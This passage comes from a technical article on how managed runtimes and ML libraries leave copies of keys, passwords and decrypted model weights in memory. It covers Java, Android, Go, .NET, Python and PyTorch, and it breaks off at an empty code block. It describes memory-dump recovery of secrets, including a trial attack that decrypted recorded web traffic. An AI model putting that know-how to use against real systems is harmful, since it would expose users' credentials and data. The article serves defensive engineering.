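Clearing in the runtime removed 69% to 76% of the keys. Many of the rest were probably in the tenured space, which HotSpot collects less often. Clearing the whole heap took four explicit collections with Serial and two with G1.

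The library wipes had no clear effect, since the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The compiler may have removed the wipes, or the new code may have kept references to objects that would otherwise have been dead. Pridgen and colleagues conclude that wiping by the application alone "will never adequately address the problem". That fits how moving collectors work, but the experiment did not test it directly, because no configuration combined library wipes with an ordinary HotSpot. The choice of library mattered more. Bouncy Castle made fewer copies of keys than Oracle's library, and the researchers recovered about half as many.

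With G1 on eight processors, clearing slowed a text-search benchmark by 200% and a stock-trading benchmark by 21%. By comparison, Chow and colleagues' secure deallocation slowed Unix programs by about 1%. Pridgen and colleagues therefore suggested that programmers mark sensitive objects, which the runtime would keep in a separate part of the heap and clear as soon as they died. CleanOS, an earlier research version of Android, instead encrypted sensitive objects that had been idle for a while and moved the key to a server, so an attacker who dumped the phone's memory would find only their ciphertext.

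These measurements describe Java from about a decade ago. The G1 collector became the default on servers in Java 9, according to OpenJDK's *JEP 248* (2015). Inside Java (2026) reports that G1 is the default in all environments from Java 27, which InfoQ (2026) listed for release on September 15, 2026. The stated reasons for the changes were shorter pauses and more predictable behavior, not the removal of old data. A Java service running with default settings today therefore probably uses a different collector from the one in the tables, but still one that moves objects.

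### A delayed wipe in Android's TLS code

Keeping keys outside the Java heap prevents the collector from copying them, but it doesn't guarantee that they are erased on time. In *Removing Secrets from Android's TLS*, Lee and Wallach (2018) ran more than 200 tests on emulators with Android 4.3 to 7 and on a Nexus 5 phone. Their app made up to 5,000 connections to a server that logged its keys, and they then searched the device's memory for those keys. Android had removed the pre-master secrets and session keys, but the master secrets, which let a client resume an earlier session, were often still there. The emulators usually kept five to seven master secrets, however many connections the app had made.

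None of these secrets appeared twice, so the moving collector was not the cause. Android stored each master secret in BoringSSL, a cryptographic library written in C, and the Java code held only a reference to it. BoringSSL counted the references to each session and wiped the secret when the count reached zero:

1. When the phone connected to a server, the count for the session rose to two, one for the connection and one for a Java object that represented the session.
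2. When the connection closed, the count fell to one.
3. The Java object gave up its reference only in its `finalize()` method, which Java calls after the collector finds that an object is unreachable.
4. Until then, the count stayed at one and BoringSSL did not wipe the secret.

BoringSSL wiped the memory correctly, but only after the garbage collector had reclaimed the corresponding Java object. Often the collector could not reclaim that object because it was still reachable. A cache kept the last ten client sessions and removed one only to make room for another, and with the default settings the cache lasted as long as the app. A separate pool dropped idle connections after five minutes, but an app that had moved to the background might not run the collector afterwards.

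Chrome for Android, which had its own TLS code, kept many more master secrets in memory. Lee and Wallach found hundreds after visits to 20 popular sites. In another test, secrets remained in memory after two days of continuous YouTube playback. Each secret was surrounded by 12 bytes of predictable values, so they could find it without already knowing it, and a search of several gigabytes took seconds. In a trial attack, they recorded the device's encrypted web traffic, left the device locked for a day, dumped its memory and decrypted a page that the user had visited.

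Lee and Wallach tried three fixes for the standard code. Wiping each secret when its connection closed worked but made it impossible to resume sessions, which slows down later connections. Clearing the caches and running the collector whenever an app moved to the background also worked, but it added work just as the user was switching apps. They preferred a background thread that deletes expired sessions from the cache, and found no long-lived master secrets when using it. None of the fixes affected Chrome. They also suggested keeping keys in a small C component and writing everything else in Java, but this works only if the C component wipes the keys without waiting for the collector.

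### Passwords in Android apps

Lee, Chen and Wallach (2019), in *Total Recall*, looked for passwords with the same method. They logged in to ten popular apps and unlocked the phone's lock screen. On Android 8, they found at least one full copy of the password after every login, and twelve copies for PasswdSafe, a password manager. They then moved each app to the background, played YouTube videos and locked the phone. In eight of the eleven cases, at least one copy was still in memory.

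The text field where users typed their passwords was one reason the passwords stayed in memory. Its buffer allocated a new array for each character and abandoned the old one, so typing a 12-character password left behind longer and longer prefixes of it. The buffer's `clear()` method only dropped the reference to the text. To read the password, most apps called `toString()`, which returned an immutable string.

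To see how much each cause contributed, Lee and colleagues changed a simple login app in stages and counted the copies:

| Version of the app | After login | After locking the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 11 |
| Without password strings (sends an empty password) | 11 | 5 |
| Also clears the text field | 4 | 0 |

Keyboard apps also left passwords in memory, because they receive a password before the login app does. Nine of 13 keyboards kept copies after the researchers logged in to Facebook and locked the phone, and a Chinese-language one kept 135. Google's reference keyboard kept the user's most recent input until it next opened, and several others behaved as if they had copied its code.

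Some developers had tried hard to remove passwords from memory. The password manager PasswdSafe counted references to each password and overwrote it three times when the count reached zero, but it didn't clear the text field. Keepass2Android, another password manager, cleared the field, used character arrays and called the garbage collector explicitly. But it first read the password from the field as a string, and the researchers found that string in a full dump of the phone's memory.

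They fixed the problem in two parts. A new text field, SecureTextView, wiped its own buffer and left no fragments. This alone cut the copies of the password in the simple app from 25 to 14 after login. The second part, KeyExporter, had the text field compute a cryptographic key from the password and give the app only that key. With both in place, they found no copies of the password in any app they could modify, even right after login.

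The changes took six lines in the simple app and 50 in PasswdSafe, which has 38,000 lines. The lock screen took about 200 lines and three days, because its code passed the PIN through more than ten methods. Lee and colleagues searched only for passwords, so the result doesn't cover the derived keys, which the apps still had in memory. But the result does show that preventing copies can work better than wiping them. The service could do something similar by decoding the server's reply directly into the cipher's key buffer, so that its other code never handles the key.

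Android's developers have since changed how the lock screen handles its PIN or password. OmniROM's *Re-land ArrayUtils* describes new methods that allocate arrays the collector can't move and make "a best effort" to wipe them. According to a comment in e Foundation's copy of the code, the owner of such an array still has to wipe it. In *locksettings*, Biggers replaced calls to `Arrays.fill` because the zeros might stay in the processor's cache for a while and because the compiler might remove the calls. Dead-store elimination is therefore a risk in Java as well as in C.

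OmniROM's *Add a finalizer to LockscreenCredential to wipe the LSKF on GC* also wipes credentials that the code failed to close. Like the finalizer in Android's TLS code, it can't run until the garbage collector does, but it is only a fallback. The new arrays also depended on a temporary setting, and e Foundation's copy of the code creates ordinary arrays when the setting is off. The methods belong to Android's internal code, so they don't help ordinary apps.

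### Password managers on Windows

*Keep your memory dump shut* (2024) tested 12 desktop password managers and 12 browser plug-ins on Windows 10 in January 2024. Each program's memory was dumped at six points, such as after entering the master password, locking the program or adding a new password. Only three desktop programs (Kaspersky, KeePass 2 and Sticky Password) and two plug-ins had no readable password in any dump. NordPass had 24 copies of a newly added password in memory.

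Some of these passwords were still in use because the program was unlocked. The best evidence about wiping comes from the test after the user locked the program, when it no longer needed readable passwords. Four of the 12 desktop programs still had at least one in memory, and in three of them it was the master password. The study doesn't trace the copies to a cause, so it provides no evidence about garbage collection in particular. It also searched only for plain text, so it would have missed passwords that a program had merely disguised.

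The researchers contacted seven vendors, and two accepted the finding as a vulnerability. Others replied that an attacker who can dump a program's memory already controls the computer and could record the user's keystrokes instead. The researchers answered that dumping the memory of 11 of the 12 desktop programs required no special privileges. A keystroke recorder also captures a password only when the user types it, whereas a single dump can reveal the master password and therefore every stored entry.

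### How Go's runtime/secret works

Go has an experimental package called `runtime/secret` that makes the runtime responsible for wiping. The service could use it like this:

```go
weights := make([]byte, size)
secret.Do(func() {
    key := fetchKey()
    decryptFile(weights, "weights.enc", key)
})
```

`secret.Do` covers the function it receives and everything that function calls, including libraries. Go's source code shows the order of events:

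1. The runtime increases a counter that marks the goroutine as being in secret mode.
2. It runs the function and catches any panic, Go's equivalent of an exception.
3. It erases the registers and stack that the function used.
4. It decreases the counter.
5. If the function panicked, the runtime raises the panic again, and it now appears to come from `secret.Do`.

`secret.Do` therefore clears secrets from the registers and stack before it returns, even after a panic. An error value in the panic may still point to secret data, which stays in memory at least as long as the value does. If the function instead ends its goroutine with `runtime.Goexit`, other cleanup code may delay the erasure. Go's *New secret package* (2025) also mentions handling for signals and for runtime interruptions of goroutines, both of which can move register contents into memory.

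Heap objects take longer to erase. According to Go's *secret* (2026), the runtime erases the heap memory allocated by the function once the collector detects that the memory is unreachable. The program controls when it drops its references, but not when the collector detects this. When a buffer grows inside `secret.Do`, the runtime eventually erases the old blocks too, which solves the problem of growing buffers described for C and Rust.

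Go's documentation warns against allocating much memory inside `secret.Do`, because tracking and erasing it adds work for the garbage collector. The example therefore creates `weights` before the call. This means the runtime won't erase the 140 GB of plaintext weights, so the service has to wipe them itself.

The package doesn't cover global variables, and it can also leak a secret through a pointer. If a cipher uses a secret byte `b` to choose a table entry and stores the address `&table[b]`, the collector may record that address in its own buffers. An attacker who finds it can subtract the table's starting address and recover `b`, according to *Go feature*, a blog post about the package.

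`secret.Do` works only on Linux with a 64-bit Intel, AMD or ARM processor. On any other system, it runs the function normally without erasing anything or reporting an error. A developer could test the service on a Mac, see it work and never notice that the key remained in memory. According to the source code, the counter doesn't increase on these systems, so `secret.Enabled()` should return false, and the function can call it to detect the problem.

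The package first appeared in Go 1.26, in February 2026, and is still experimental in Go 1.27, released on August 19 (Go, 2026). Developers have to set `GOEXPERIMENT=runtimesecret` when they build the program, and the Go project doesn't promise to keep the package compatible in later versions. The 1.27 release notes list one change to the package, which is that goroutines started by code in secret mode now run in secret mode too (Go, 2026). In 1.26, they were not protected. *Go feature* describes the package as mainly for developers of cryptographic libraries, so most applications would benefit only if their libraries adopted it.

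### Arrays and off-heap memory in Java and .NET

Java has no equivalent of `secret.Do`. Since 2003, its cryptography guide has recommended character arrays for passwords because, unlike strings, a program can overwrite them. Include Security recommends them too. Overwriting the array removes the current copy immediately, but it doesn't remove copies left behind when the garbage collector moved the array, or strings that a library made from it. Overwriting works best if the program fills, uses and wipes the array before the next collection. The service can't count on that, because decrypting 140 GB takes long enough for many collections to occur.

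Java programs can avoid the moves by storing the key outside the heap. The foreign memory interface, a standard part of Java since version 22, lets a program allocate such memory and free it at a definite point:

```java
try (Arena arena = Arena.ofConfined()) {
    MemorySegment key = arena.allocate(32);
    try {
        fetchKey(key);
        decryptFile("weights.enc", key);
    } finally {
        key.fill((byte) 0);
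    }
}
```

The `finally` block wipes the key even if decryption fails. This helps only if `decryptFile` passes the key to a native library such as OpenSSL. Java's standard class for secret keys, `SecretKeySpec`, takes an ordinary byte array and makes its own copy, so using it would put the key back on the heap.

.NET, Microsoft's platform for C#, also has a moving collector, but a program can ask for an array that stays in place:

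```csharp
byte[] key = GC.AllocateArray<byte>(32, pinned: true);
try {
    FetchKey(key);
    DecryptFile("weights.enc", key);
} finally {
    CryptographicOperations.ZeroMemory(key);
}
```

Pinning the array from the start matters because the collector may otherwise move it before the program pins it. `ZeroMemory` is .NET's counterpart to `explicit_bzero`, and Microsoft marks it so that the compiler won't optimize the wipe away. As in Java, the standard AES class keeps its own copy of the key in an ordinary array.

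.NET also has a `SecureString` class, which stores text outside the managed heap and lets the program clear it. It encrypts the text on Windows but not on Linux or macOS. A program has to turn the text back into plain characters to use it, so the class shortens the time a password is exposed but can't prevent exposure. Microsoft advises against using `SecureString` in new code and recommends avoiding passwords where possible, using certificates or Windows authentication instead.

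| Method | Who can wipe the secret | Can the collector copy it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java `String` | Nobody | Yes | Stays until the runtime reuses the memory |
| Java `char[]` or `byte[]` | The program | Yes | Copies from earlier moves |
| Java off-heap memory | The program | No | Standard cryptographic classes need a heap array |
| .NET pinned array | The program | No | Libraries make ordinary copies |
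| .NET `SecureString` | The program | No | Plain text appears whenever the program uses it |
| Go `secret.Do` | The runtime | No | Delayed heap erasure; does nothing on most platforms |

### Arguments over partial wiping

None of these methods guarantees that every copy is gone, so developers disagree about whether they are worth using. Their value depends partly on how much memory an attacker can read. An attacker who can dump all of it gets the password if even one copy remains, but having fewer copies helps against a bug that discloses only part of it. If such a bug gives an attacker a 1% chance of reading any particular copy, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one of *n* copies is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 22% for the 25 copies in Lee and colleagues' original app and about 4% for the four that remained after their changes.

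Partial wiping can help even against a full dump if the program handles many secrets. When Pridgen and colleagues cleared the Java heap, the number of recoverable keys for the Apache client with Oracle's library fell from 3,052 to 944, so an attacker with the dump could have decrypted about 2,100 fewer sessions. The service has only one data key, so removing only some of its copies does not bring this benefit.

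The main argument against partial wiping is that it can mislead people, but developers can reduce that risk by checking whether a wipe worked. PasswdSafe's developers overwrote passwords three times while the text field kept its own copy, and the name `SecureString` implies more protection than the class provides. Some password-manager vendors similarly said they didn't disguise passwords in memory because doing so might create a false sense of security. Lee and colleagues found the copies that PasswdSafe had missed by typing a known password and searching a memory dump for it. The service's developers could do the same with a test key, provided they also search for its text form and its round keys.

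## Tracing a key and a weights file through Python and PyTorch

Developers usually write services that run AI models in Python with PyTorch, a library that stores tensors and computes with them. CPython, the standard Python interpreter, frees most objects as soon as nothing refers to them. It never moves an object to a new address, so it doesn't leave old copies behind as a moving collector does in Java. Python programs still leave copies in memory because many ordinary function calls copy their input, and a program can't overwrite values of Python's usual types for text and binary data.

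### From the server's reply to the cipher

Suppose the key server sends the data key inside JSON, a common text format, as 44 base64 characters. The service could read it in four lines:

```python
reply = fetch_reply()                    # b'{"key": "..."}'
fields = json.loads(reply)
key = base64.b64decode(fields["key"])
cipher = AESGCM(key)
```

By the last line, the data key has been in at least six places:

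| Where | Form of the key | Can the program overwrite it? |
|---|---|---|
| `reply`, a `bytes` object | Base64 text | No |
| A string that `json.loads` makes from the whole reply | Base64 text | No, and it has no reference to it |
| `fields["key"]`, a string | Base64 text | No |
| A `bytes` object that `b64decode` makes from that string | Base64 text | No, and it has no reference to it |
| `key`, a `bytes` object | 32 raw bytes | No |
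| `cipher` | Round keys in OpenSSL's memory | No, but OpenSSL can |

The HTTP and TLS libraries may hold further copies of the reply.

Slicing the key out of the reply by hand doesn't help much. `reply[9:53]` copies the key's 44 characters into a new `bytes` object. `memoryview(reply)[9:53]` avoids the copy, because a `memoryview` only refers to another object's memory, but the key is still in `reply`, which is immutable.

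The statement `del key` removes the name `key`. If nothing else refers to the object, CPython frees it immediately but doesn't clear its memory. The data in a `bytes` object follows a 32-byte header. When CPython's usual allocator frees a small block, it overwrites only the first 8 bytes, with a pointer. All 32 bytes of the key therefore survive until a new object of similar size gets the same block.

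The cipher object is the exception, because deleting the last reference to `cipher` should make the package free the underlying OpenSSL object, which triggers OpenSSL's wipe of its own copy.

### Decryption into a caller's buffer

The `AESGCM` class comes from the python-cryptography package, imported as `cryptography`. Its maintainers say the package doesn't wipe memory by default because "there is no way to clear immutable structures such as `bytes`". They suggest that users who want wiping pass in a mutable type and overwrite it afterwards. Many of the package's functions accept any object that gives access to its memory, such as a `bytearray`, Python's mutable counterpart to `bytes`.

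Until recently, this advice worked better for inputs than for outputs. Cryptography's *Authenticated encryption* describes two ways to decrypt with AES-GCM, a mode of AES that also detects tampering. The older method, `decrypt`, returns the plaintext as a new `bytes` object, which the program can't wipe. The newer one, `decrypt_into`, writes the plaintext into a buffer that the caller supplies. The buffer must be exactly 16 bytes shorter than the encrypted data, because the last 16 bytes are a tag for detecting tampering.

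The package added `decrypt_into` in version 47.0.0, released on April 24, 2026, according to its changelog. The same release added the method for five other ciphers and gave ten key-derivation functions a similar one, `derive_into`. The package's lower-level cipher interface already had a method for writing into a caller's buffer, `update_into`. Version 46.0.5, which Debian has packaged, doesn't have `decrypt_into`. Version 46.0.7 fixed a buffer overflow that could occur with non-contiguous buffers, such as a view of every second byte, so anyone who relies on mutable buffers should avoid older versions.

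`AESGCM` cannot encrypt more than 2³¹ − 1 bytes at a time. The owner of the example's 140 GB file therefore has to encrypt it in at least 66 pieces, and the service has to decrypt it piece by piece. This restriction is useful because the service never needs the whole plaintext in one buffer.

### A safer pattern for the key

The service can avoid all five Python copies in the table if the key server sends the 32 bytes without JSON or base64:

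```python
def load_weights(tls):
    key = bytearray(32)
    view = memoryview(key)
    try:
        receive_exactly(tls, view)       # fills view using tls.recv_into
        cipher = AESGCM(key)
        decrypt_file(cipher, "weights.enc")
    finally:
        view[:] = bytes(32)
```

The function creates the buffer first and lets the network connection fill it. The last line copies 32 zeros over the key, even if decryption fails. CPython carries out this assignment as written, so dead-store elimination won't remove it. While the `memoryview` exists, Python also blocks changes to the size of the `bytearray`, so a later edit can't make it grow and leave an old memory block behind.

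The wipe has to come after the last decryption, because the `cryptography` library doesn't specify whether `AESGCM` copies the key at the start or keeps referring to the caller's buffer. If it keeps referring to the buffer, wiping early could make the service decrypt with a key of zeros.

The pattern has several gaps. OpenSSL keeps received plaintext in its own buffer until more data replaces it. The `SSL_OP_CLEANSE_PLAINTEXT` option makes OpenSSL wipe that buffer, but it is off by default. Most HTTP libraries also return `bytes`, so the service has to read from the connection directly. If the server sends only base64, Python's standard decoder returns `bytes` even when its input is a `bytearray`. Hexadecimal is easier to handle because `bytearray.fromhex` returns a `bytearray` and, since Python 3.14, also accepts one as input.

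Later code can also copy the key out of the buffer. `key[:16]`, `bytes(key)` and `key.hex()` each create a new object. Calls from Python into another language can also create copies. PyO3, a library that connects Python and Rust, includes a test in which converting a Python `bytearray` to Rust's `Bytes` type copies the data. python-cryptography also uses PyO3, but its builds for newer Python versions give Rust direct access to the caller's memory through a different interface.

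If decryption fails and an error-reporting tool stores the exception, `cipher` stays in memory with its round keys, even though the `finally` block has wiped `key`. This happens because Python attaches a traceback to each exception, and the traceback refers to the local variables of the functions that were running. If the service forks a worker process while the key is in memory, the worker gets its own copy, which the parent's wipe doesn't affect.

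Python also has a debugging option, `PYTHONMALLOC=debug`, that overwrites each block with the byte `0xDD` when Python frees it. This would clear the four text copies as well. But it slows the program down and doesn't cover memory that OpenSSL or PyTorch allocates directly, so it can at most supplement other wiping methods.

### Why overwriting `bytes` through ctypes is unsafe

Some programmers try to wipe a `bytes` object with ctypes, a standard module that lets Python call C functions:

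```python
ctypes.memset(id(key) + 32, 0, len(key))
```

In CPython, `id(key)` is the object's address, and adding 32 skips the header. On an ordinary 64-bit build, this line sets the key's bytes to zero. On a build that lays out the object differently, it would overwrite something else and might crash the program.

Overwriting a `bytes` object in place can also change data elsewhere in the program. `bytes` objects are meant to be immutable, so Python shares them freely. `bytes(key)` and `key[:]` return the same object, not a copy, so if a library "copied" the key this way, its key would be zeroed too. CPython also keeps a single shared object for each one-byte value, so overwriting `b"A"` would turn almost every `b"A"` in the program into a zero byte. `bytes` objects also store their hash after Python first computes it, so looking up an entry in a dictionary that used the key as an index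 might fail.

python-cryptography once broke this rule by accident. In affected versions, `update_into` accepted immutable objects as output buffers and wrote into them. Tenable's *CVE-2023-23931* describes the result as "violating fundamental rules of Python and resulting in corrupted output". The bug had existed since version 1.8, and the method now raises an exception instead.

Even if the ctypes call worked safely, it would clear only the one object the programmer can name. The temporary objects inside `json.loads` and `b64decode` would remain.

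### The weights, copy by copy

The weights pass through more hands than the key. In PyTorch, the numbers of a tensor are in a block of memory called its storage, and several tensors can share one storage. A model is an object with a named set of tensors, and a state dict is a dictionary that maps the names to the tensors. The usual steps are:

| Step | Does it copy? | Who manages the result | When the program deletes the result |
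|---|---|---|---|
| Read the encrypted file | Yes, but only ciphertext | Python | Freed |
| `cipher.decrypt` | Yes | Python | Freed, not cleared |
| `cipher.decrypt_into` | Writes into an existing buffer | The caller | Depends on the buffer |
| `io.BytesIO(data)`, a file object in memory | No for `bytes`, yes for a `bytearray` | Python | Freed, not cleared |
| `torch.load` | Yes | PyTorch's ordinary CPU allocator | Freed, not cleared |
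| Type conversion or quantization | Yes, unless the tensor already has the right type | The allocator for the CPU or GPU | Freed or cached, not cleared |
| `model.load_state_dict` | Yes, unless the program passes `assign=True` | The model | Freed or cached, not cleared |
| `tensor.pin_memory()` | Yes | PyTorch's caching allocator for page-locked memory | Cached, not cleared |
| `tensor.to("cuda")` | Yes | PyTorch's caching allocator for the GPU | Cached, not cleared |

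"Freed" assumes that nothing else refers to the same memory.

`BytesIO` shares the memory of a `bytes` object until the program writes to the `BytesIO`, but it copies a `bytearray`, the safer type, immediately. A programmer who decrypted 140 GB into a `bytearray` to wipe it later would therefore create a second 140 GB by passing it to `BytesIO`. A program can overwrite the contents of a `BytesIO` through its `getbuffer()` method, but if another variable still refers to the original `bytes` object, CPython first makes a private copy. The program then wipes that copy and leaves the original intact.

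By default, `load_state_dict` makes another copy of the weights, which is easy to overlook because the call looks like the end of loading. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) explains that a program first loads the state dict from its file and then restores the model from it. By then the model already has tensors of the right shapes, and `load_state_dict` copies the values into them. With `assign=True`, the model uses the loaded tensors instead.

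Converting weights to another number format also creates new tensors. If the service quantized its model from 2 bytes per parameter to 1, storing each parameter with less precision, the result would take up 70 GB. The smaller model would still be usable, and therefore just as secret, and the 140 GB original would remain in memory until the service dropped it. A function in LMCache, a cache for data that language models reuse, takes a `bytearray` and, in one short line, converts it to `bytes`, has the safetensors library build a tensor from that, and converts the tensor to the required type. Each step can copy the data.

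What happens to freed memory depends on the size of the block. On Linux, glibc returns any block larger than 32 MiB to the operating system as soon as the program frees it. Most of a large model is in tensors bigger than that, so once they are deleted, a memory-disclosure bug in the service can't expose their data, though someone with kernel or physical access may still be able to read it. Smaller tensors, such as a 16 KB vector of 8,192 parameters, can stay in the process's heap. Some services use a different allocator, which may keep larger blocks too.

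### Wiping a tensor before deleting it

In PyTorch, `tensor.zero_()` wipes a tensor by setting every element to zero in place. The program has to call it before `del`, because afterwards it can no longer refer to the memory. But the tensor may cover only part of the underlying memory, or may not own it.

PyTorch's notes on saving files include an example of the first problem. A program creates a tensor of 999 numbers, takes the first five as a smaller tensor, saves only the small one and loads it again. The loaded tensor has five elements, but its storage still contains all 999. Calling `zero_()` on it would leave 994 numbers in place. To clear them all, the program has to call `tensor.untyped_storage().fill_(0)`, which it should do only if no other tensor still needs that storage.

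Tensors can also share memory with Python objects. A reply in the forum thread *Creating tensor directly from bytes* recommends `torch.from_numpy` for turning `bytes` into a tensor without copying. Calling `zero_()` on such a tensor overwrites the original `bytes` object, which causes the same problems as the ctypes trick. PyTorch prints a warning when a program creates a tensor from read-only memory, but it doesn't prevent writes to that memory.

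Memory-mapped files cause the opposite problem. Mapping a file makes its contents appear in a program's memory, and the operating system reads each page from disk when the program first uses it. By default, PyTorch maps files in `MAP_PRIVATE` mode, in which a program's changes never reach the file. If the service calls `zero_()` on a mapped tensor, the zeros go into new private pages, and the plaintext stays in the file and in the page cache, where Linux keeps recently used file contents. The other mode, `MAP_SHARED`, would write the zeros to the file.

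### Page-locked memory and GPU memory

GPUs copy directly only from page-locked memory, so when a program sends an ordinary tensor to one, the driver first copies it into its own page-locked buffer, which the program can't access to wipe. Going through the driver's buffer can make transfers two or three times slower, so programs copy the data into page-locked memory themselves.

PyTorch keeps page-locked memory after the tensor using it is deleted. *Pinned memory* (ezyang, 2026) shows this with a short program that allocates a 256 MiB page-locked tensor, deletes it, runs Python's garbage collector and waits for the GPU to finish. No tensor then uses the memory, but PyTorch still owns all 256 MiB. PyTorch keeps the memory because locking it takes milliseconds, programs tend to need the same sizes again, and some recorded sequences of GPU operations require a buffer to stay at the same address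 for as long as the program replays them. A leftover copy in such a block stays in the process's memory, where a memory-disclosure bug can reach it, until PyTorch reuses the block or the process exits.

The block may also be larger than the tensor, because PyTorch rounds each page-locked allocation up to a power of two. A weight matrix of 8,192 by 28,672 numbers, a common size in models with 70 billion parameters, takes 448 MiB and gets a block of 512 MiB. If a smaller tensor uses the block next, some of the old weights remain in the block past the end of the new tensor.

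Wiping page-locked memory too early corrupts the model. If the program requests a copy with `non_blocking=True`, PyTorch returns while the GPU is still reading the memory. PyTorch doesn't reuse a deleted block during a transfer, but it can't prevent the program from calling `zero_()` on a tensor that the GPU hasn't finished reading. The service has to wait for the transfer to finish before wiping the memory, for example with `torch.cuda.synchronize()`.

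PyTorch has a separate caching allocator for GPU memory. In *A guide to PyTorch's CUDA Caching Allocator*, zdevito (2022) explains that PyTorch keeps the GPU memory it has used until the user specifically releases it. If the service loads 16-bit weights onto a GPU, quantizes them there and deletes the originals, the originals stay in PyTorch's cache until later tensors overwrite them.

According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), frameworks keep a running model's weights in large, contiguous regions of GPU memory. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode restricts who can read that memory, but the weights in it are still plaintext. CloakLM therefore shuffles the layout of the weights to make it harder to rebuild a model from a raw copy of GPU memory, though it isn't meant to keep the weights secret.

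### What `gc.collect` and `empty_cache` do

Programmers who want to get rid of a model often write something like this:

```python
del model
gc.collect()
torch.cuda.empty_cache()
```

None of these lines overwrites the weights. `del model` removes one reference, and if it was the last one, Python frees the model at once. `gc.collect()` frees objects that the program can no longer reach but that refer to each other in a circle, so their reference counts never reach zero by themselves. It doesn't free an object that a forgotten variable or a stored exception still refers to.

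`torch.cuda.empty_cache()` returns unused GPU memory to the driver. PyTorch's *torch.cuda.memory.empty_cache* says this is to make the memory available to other GPU applications, and gives no guarantee about its contents. A reply in *About torch.cuda.empty_cache()* advises against using the function except in rare cases, because PyTorch can reuse the cached memory and releasing it slows programs. This advice is sound for performance but doesn't address protecting secrets.

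The function also doesn't release page-locked memory. `torch.accelerator.empty_host_cache()`, which is public from PyTorch 2.12, does, but ezyang points out that it releases only blocks that no transfer is still using. A service can instead set `pinned_max_cached_size_mb` so that PyTorch returns blocks above a chosen size as soon as their transfers finish. Neither method releases an optional reserved segment of page-locked memory, which PyTorch keeps until the process exits.

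Releasing memory after a wipe is still worthwhile because it removes from the process anything in main memory that the wipe missed. The correct order is to wait for transfers to finish, overwrite the data, delete the tensor, and then empty the caches.

### Four ways to load the file

PyTorch's standard loader, `torch.load`, first places each storage in CPU memory and then moves it to the right device, according to PyTorch's *torch.load* documentation. A program can pass it the decrypted file in a `BytesIO`, so the plaintext never has to reach a disk. If the program asks for the tensors on a GPU, PyTorch moves them one storage at a time, but the whole decrypted file has to stay in memory until loading finishes. `torch.load` can also map a file instead of reading it, but only from a filesystem path.

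Safetensors, a file format from the AI company Hugging Face, consists of a readable header followed by the raw numbers. Its function for loading from `bytes` copies each tensor into a new `bytearray` and builds a PyTorch tensor on top of that copy. The stated reason for the copy is that PyTorch and NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays, need memory they can change. All the tensors are in main memory before the program can send any of them to a GPU.

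Loading safetensors from a mapped file avoids that copy. The function in Hugging Face's *Torch API* takes a filename and a device, and CPU tensors can use the mapped file directly. Hugging Face's *Numpy API* also lists a newer option, `pread`, which reads the data into the program's own memory instead. Both methods need a decrypted file, and writing one to disk would undo much of the benefit of encrypting the weights. The service could use an in-memory filesystem, but the kernel would manage the file's pages and could swap them to disk, and the file would remain after the service exited unless someone deleted it.

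A loader with built-in decryption needs neither a plaintext file nor a separate decrypted buffer for the whole model, but it may still make several copies of the data. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends safetensors by encrypting each tensor with its own key and protecting those keys with a master key. When the prototype loaded a tensor of about 300 MiB, memory use reached nearly 900 MiB. It read the encrypted data into one buffer, decrypted it into another, and copied the result again to pass it from Rust to Python.

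The same ratio held for whole models. Loading a 32-billion-parameter model into PyTorch took 61,886 MiB of memory at peak with ordinary safetensors and 185,507 MiB with CryptoTensors. The prototype therefore seems to have kept most of its buffers until loading finished, which fits Zhu and colleagues' description of a cache for decrypted tensors. For the 300 MiB tensor, decryption took only 13.5% of the loading time, and copying and converting the data took most of the rest, so removing copies would make this loader faster as well as safer.

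CryptoTensors also shows how a new file format can increase the number of keys. The 32-billion-parameter model has 707 tensors, so a fully encrypted file has a key for each, plus the master key. In version 0.2.3, its encryption source file decrypts data in place and omits keys from debugging output, but has no code to wipe the keys. It relies on ring, the Rust library whose maintainer leaves wiping to the application.

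Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave, decrypts weights in place, so it needs no second buffer for the plaintext. Tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption* describes how it splits the weights into chunks of up to 2 MiB and stores the tags for detecting tampering separately. Each encrypted chunk is then exactly as long as its plaintext, so Tensorizer can overwrite the ciphertext with the plaintext. It decrypts 31 GiB per second on about 26 processor cores, or 140 GB in a little over four seconds. CoreWeave says Tensorizer streams the model through a buffer the size of the largest tensor, and vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* describes loading directly to the GPU.

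The way a program uses Tensorizer can undo this. CoreWeave's *tensorizer* warns that passing the loaded weights to Hugging Face's Transformers library as a state dict creates "three or more copies of the data", though this may not apply to current versions of Transformers. Tensorizer's examples also read the key from a file as immutable `bytes`, or derive it from a passphrase in an environment variable. The passphrase stays in the process's environment, and any program the service starts inherits it by default.

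The figures below are rough estimates for each loader in the example, assuming the program loads all 140 GB onto GPUs and holds the decrypted file in a single buffer if the loader needs one.

| Loader | Needs a plaintext file? | Plaintext in main memory at peak |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.load` from `BytesIO`, straight to the GPUs | No | 140 GB plus one storage |
| Safetensors from `bytes` | No | 280 GB |
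| Safetensors from a mapped file | Yes | Up to 140 GB, in the page cache |
| CryptoTensors prototype | No | About 280 GB, plus 140 GB of ciphertext |
| Tensorizer | No | About the size of the largest tensor |

### Counting copies for 140 GB

A straightforward program for the example service might build the whole model in main memory before moving it to the GPUs:

```python
parts = [cipher.decrypt(nonce, data, None)
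         for nonce, data in read_pieces("weights.enc")]
plain = b"".join(parts)
state = torch.load(io.BytesIO(plain), map_location="cpu")
model.load_state_dict(state)
move_to_gpus(model)
```

Nothing in this code looks wasteful, but it makes four full copies of the plaintext in main memory:

| After this step | Plaintext in main memory | Variables that hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting the pieces | 140 GB | `parts` |
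| Joining them | 280 GB | `parts`, `plain` |
| `torch.load` | 420 GB | `parts`, `plain`, `state` |
| `load_state_dict` | 560 GB | `parts`, `plain`, `state`, `model` |
| Moving the model to the GPUs | 420 GB | `parts`, `plain`, `state` |

The service now needs only the copy on the GPUs, but main memory still holds three others. If these are global variables, they may stay there for as long as the service runs. Deleting each copy as soon as the next exists would halve peak memory use to 280 GB, but the program would still write all four copies and clear none of them. Afterwards, between 280 and 560 GB of freed pages would contain weights, depending on how many pages from earlier copies Linux had reused for later ones.

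The alternative is to decrypt one tensor at a time into a single page-locked buffer. This requires a file in which each tensor is a separate encrypted piece, and a model whose empty tensors are already on the GPUs:

```python
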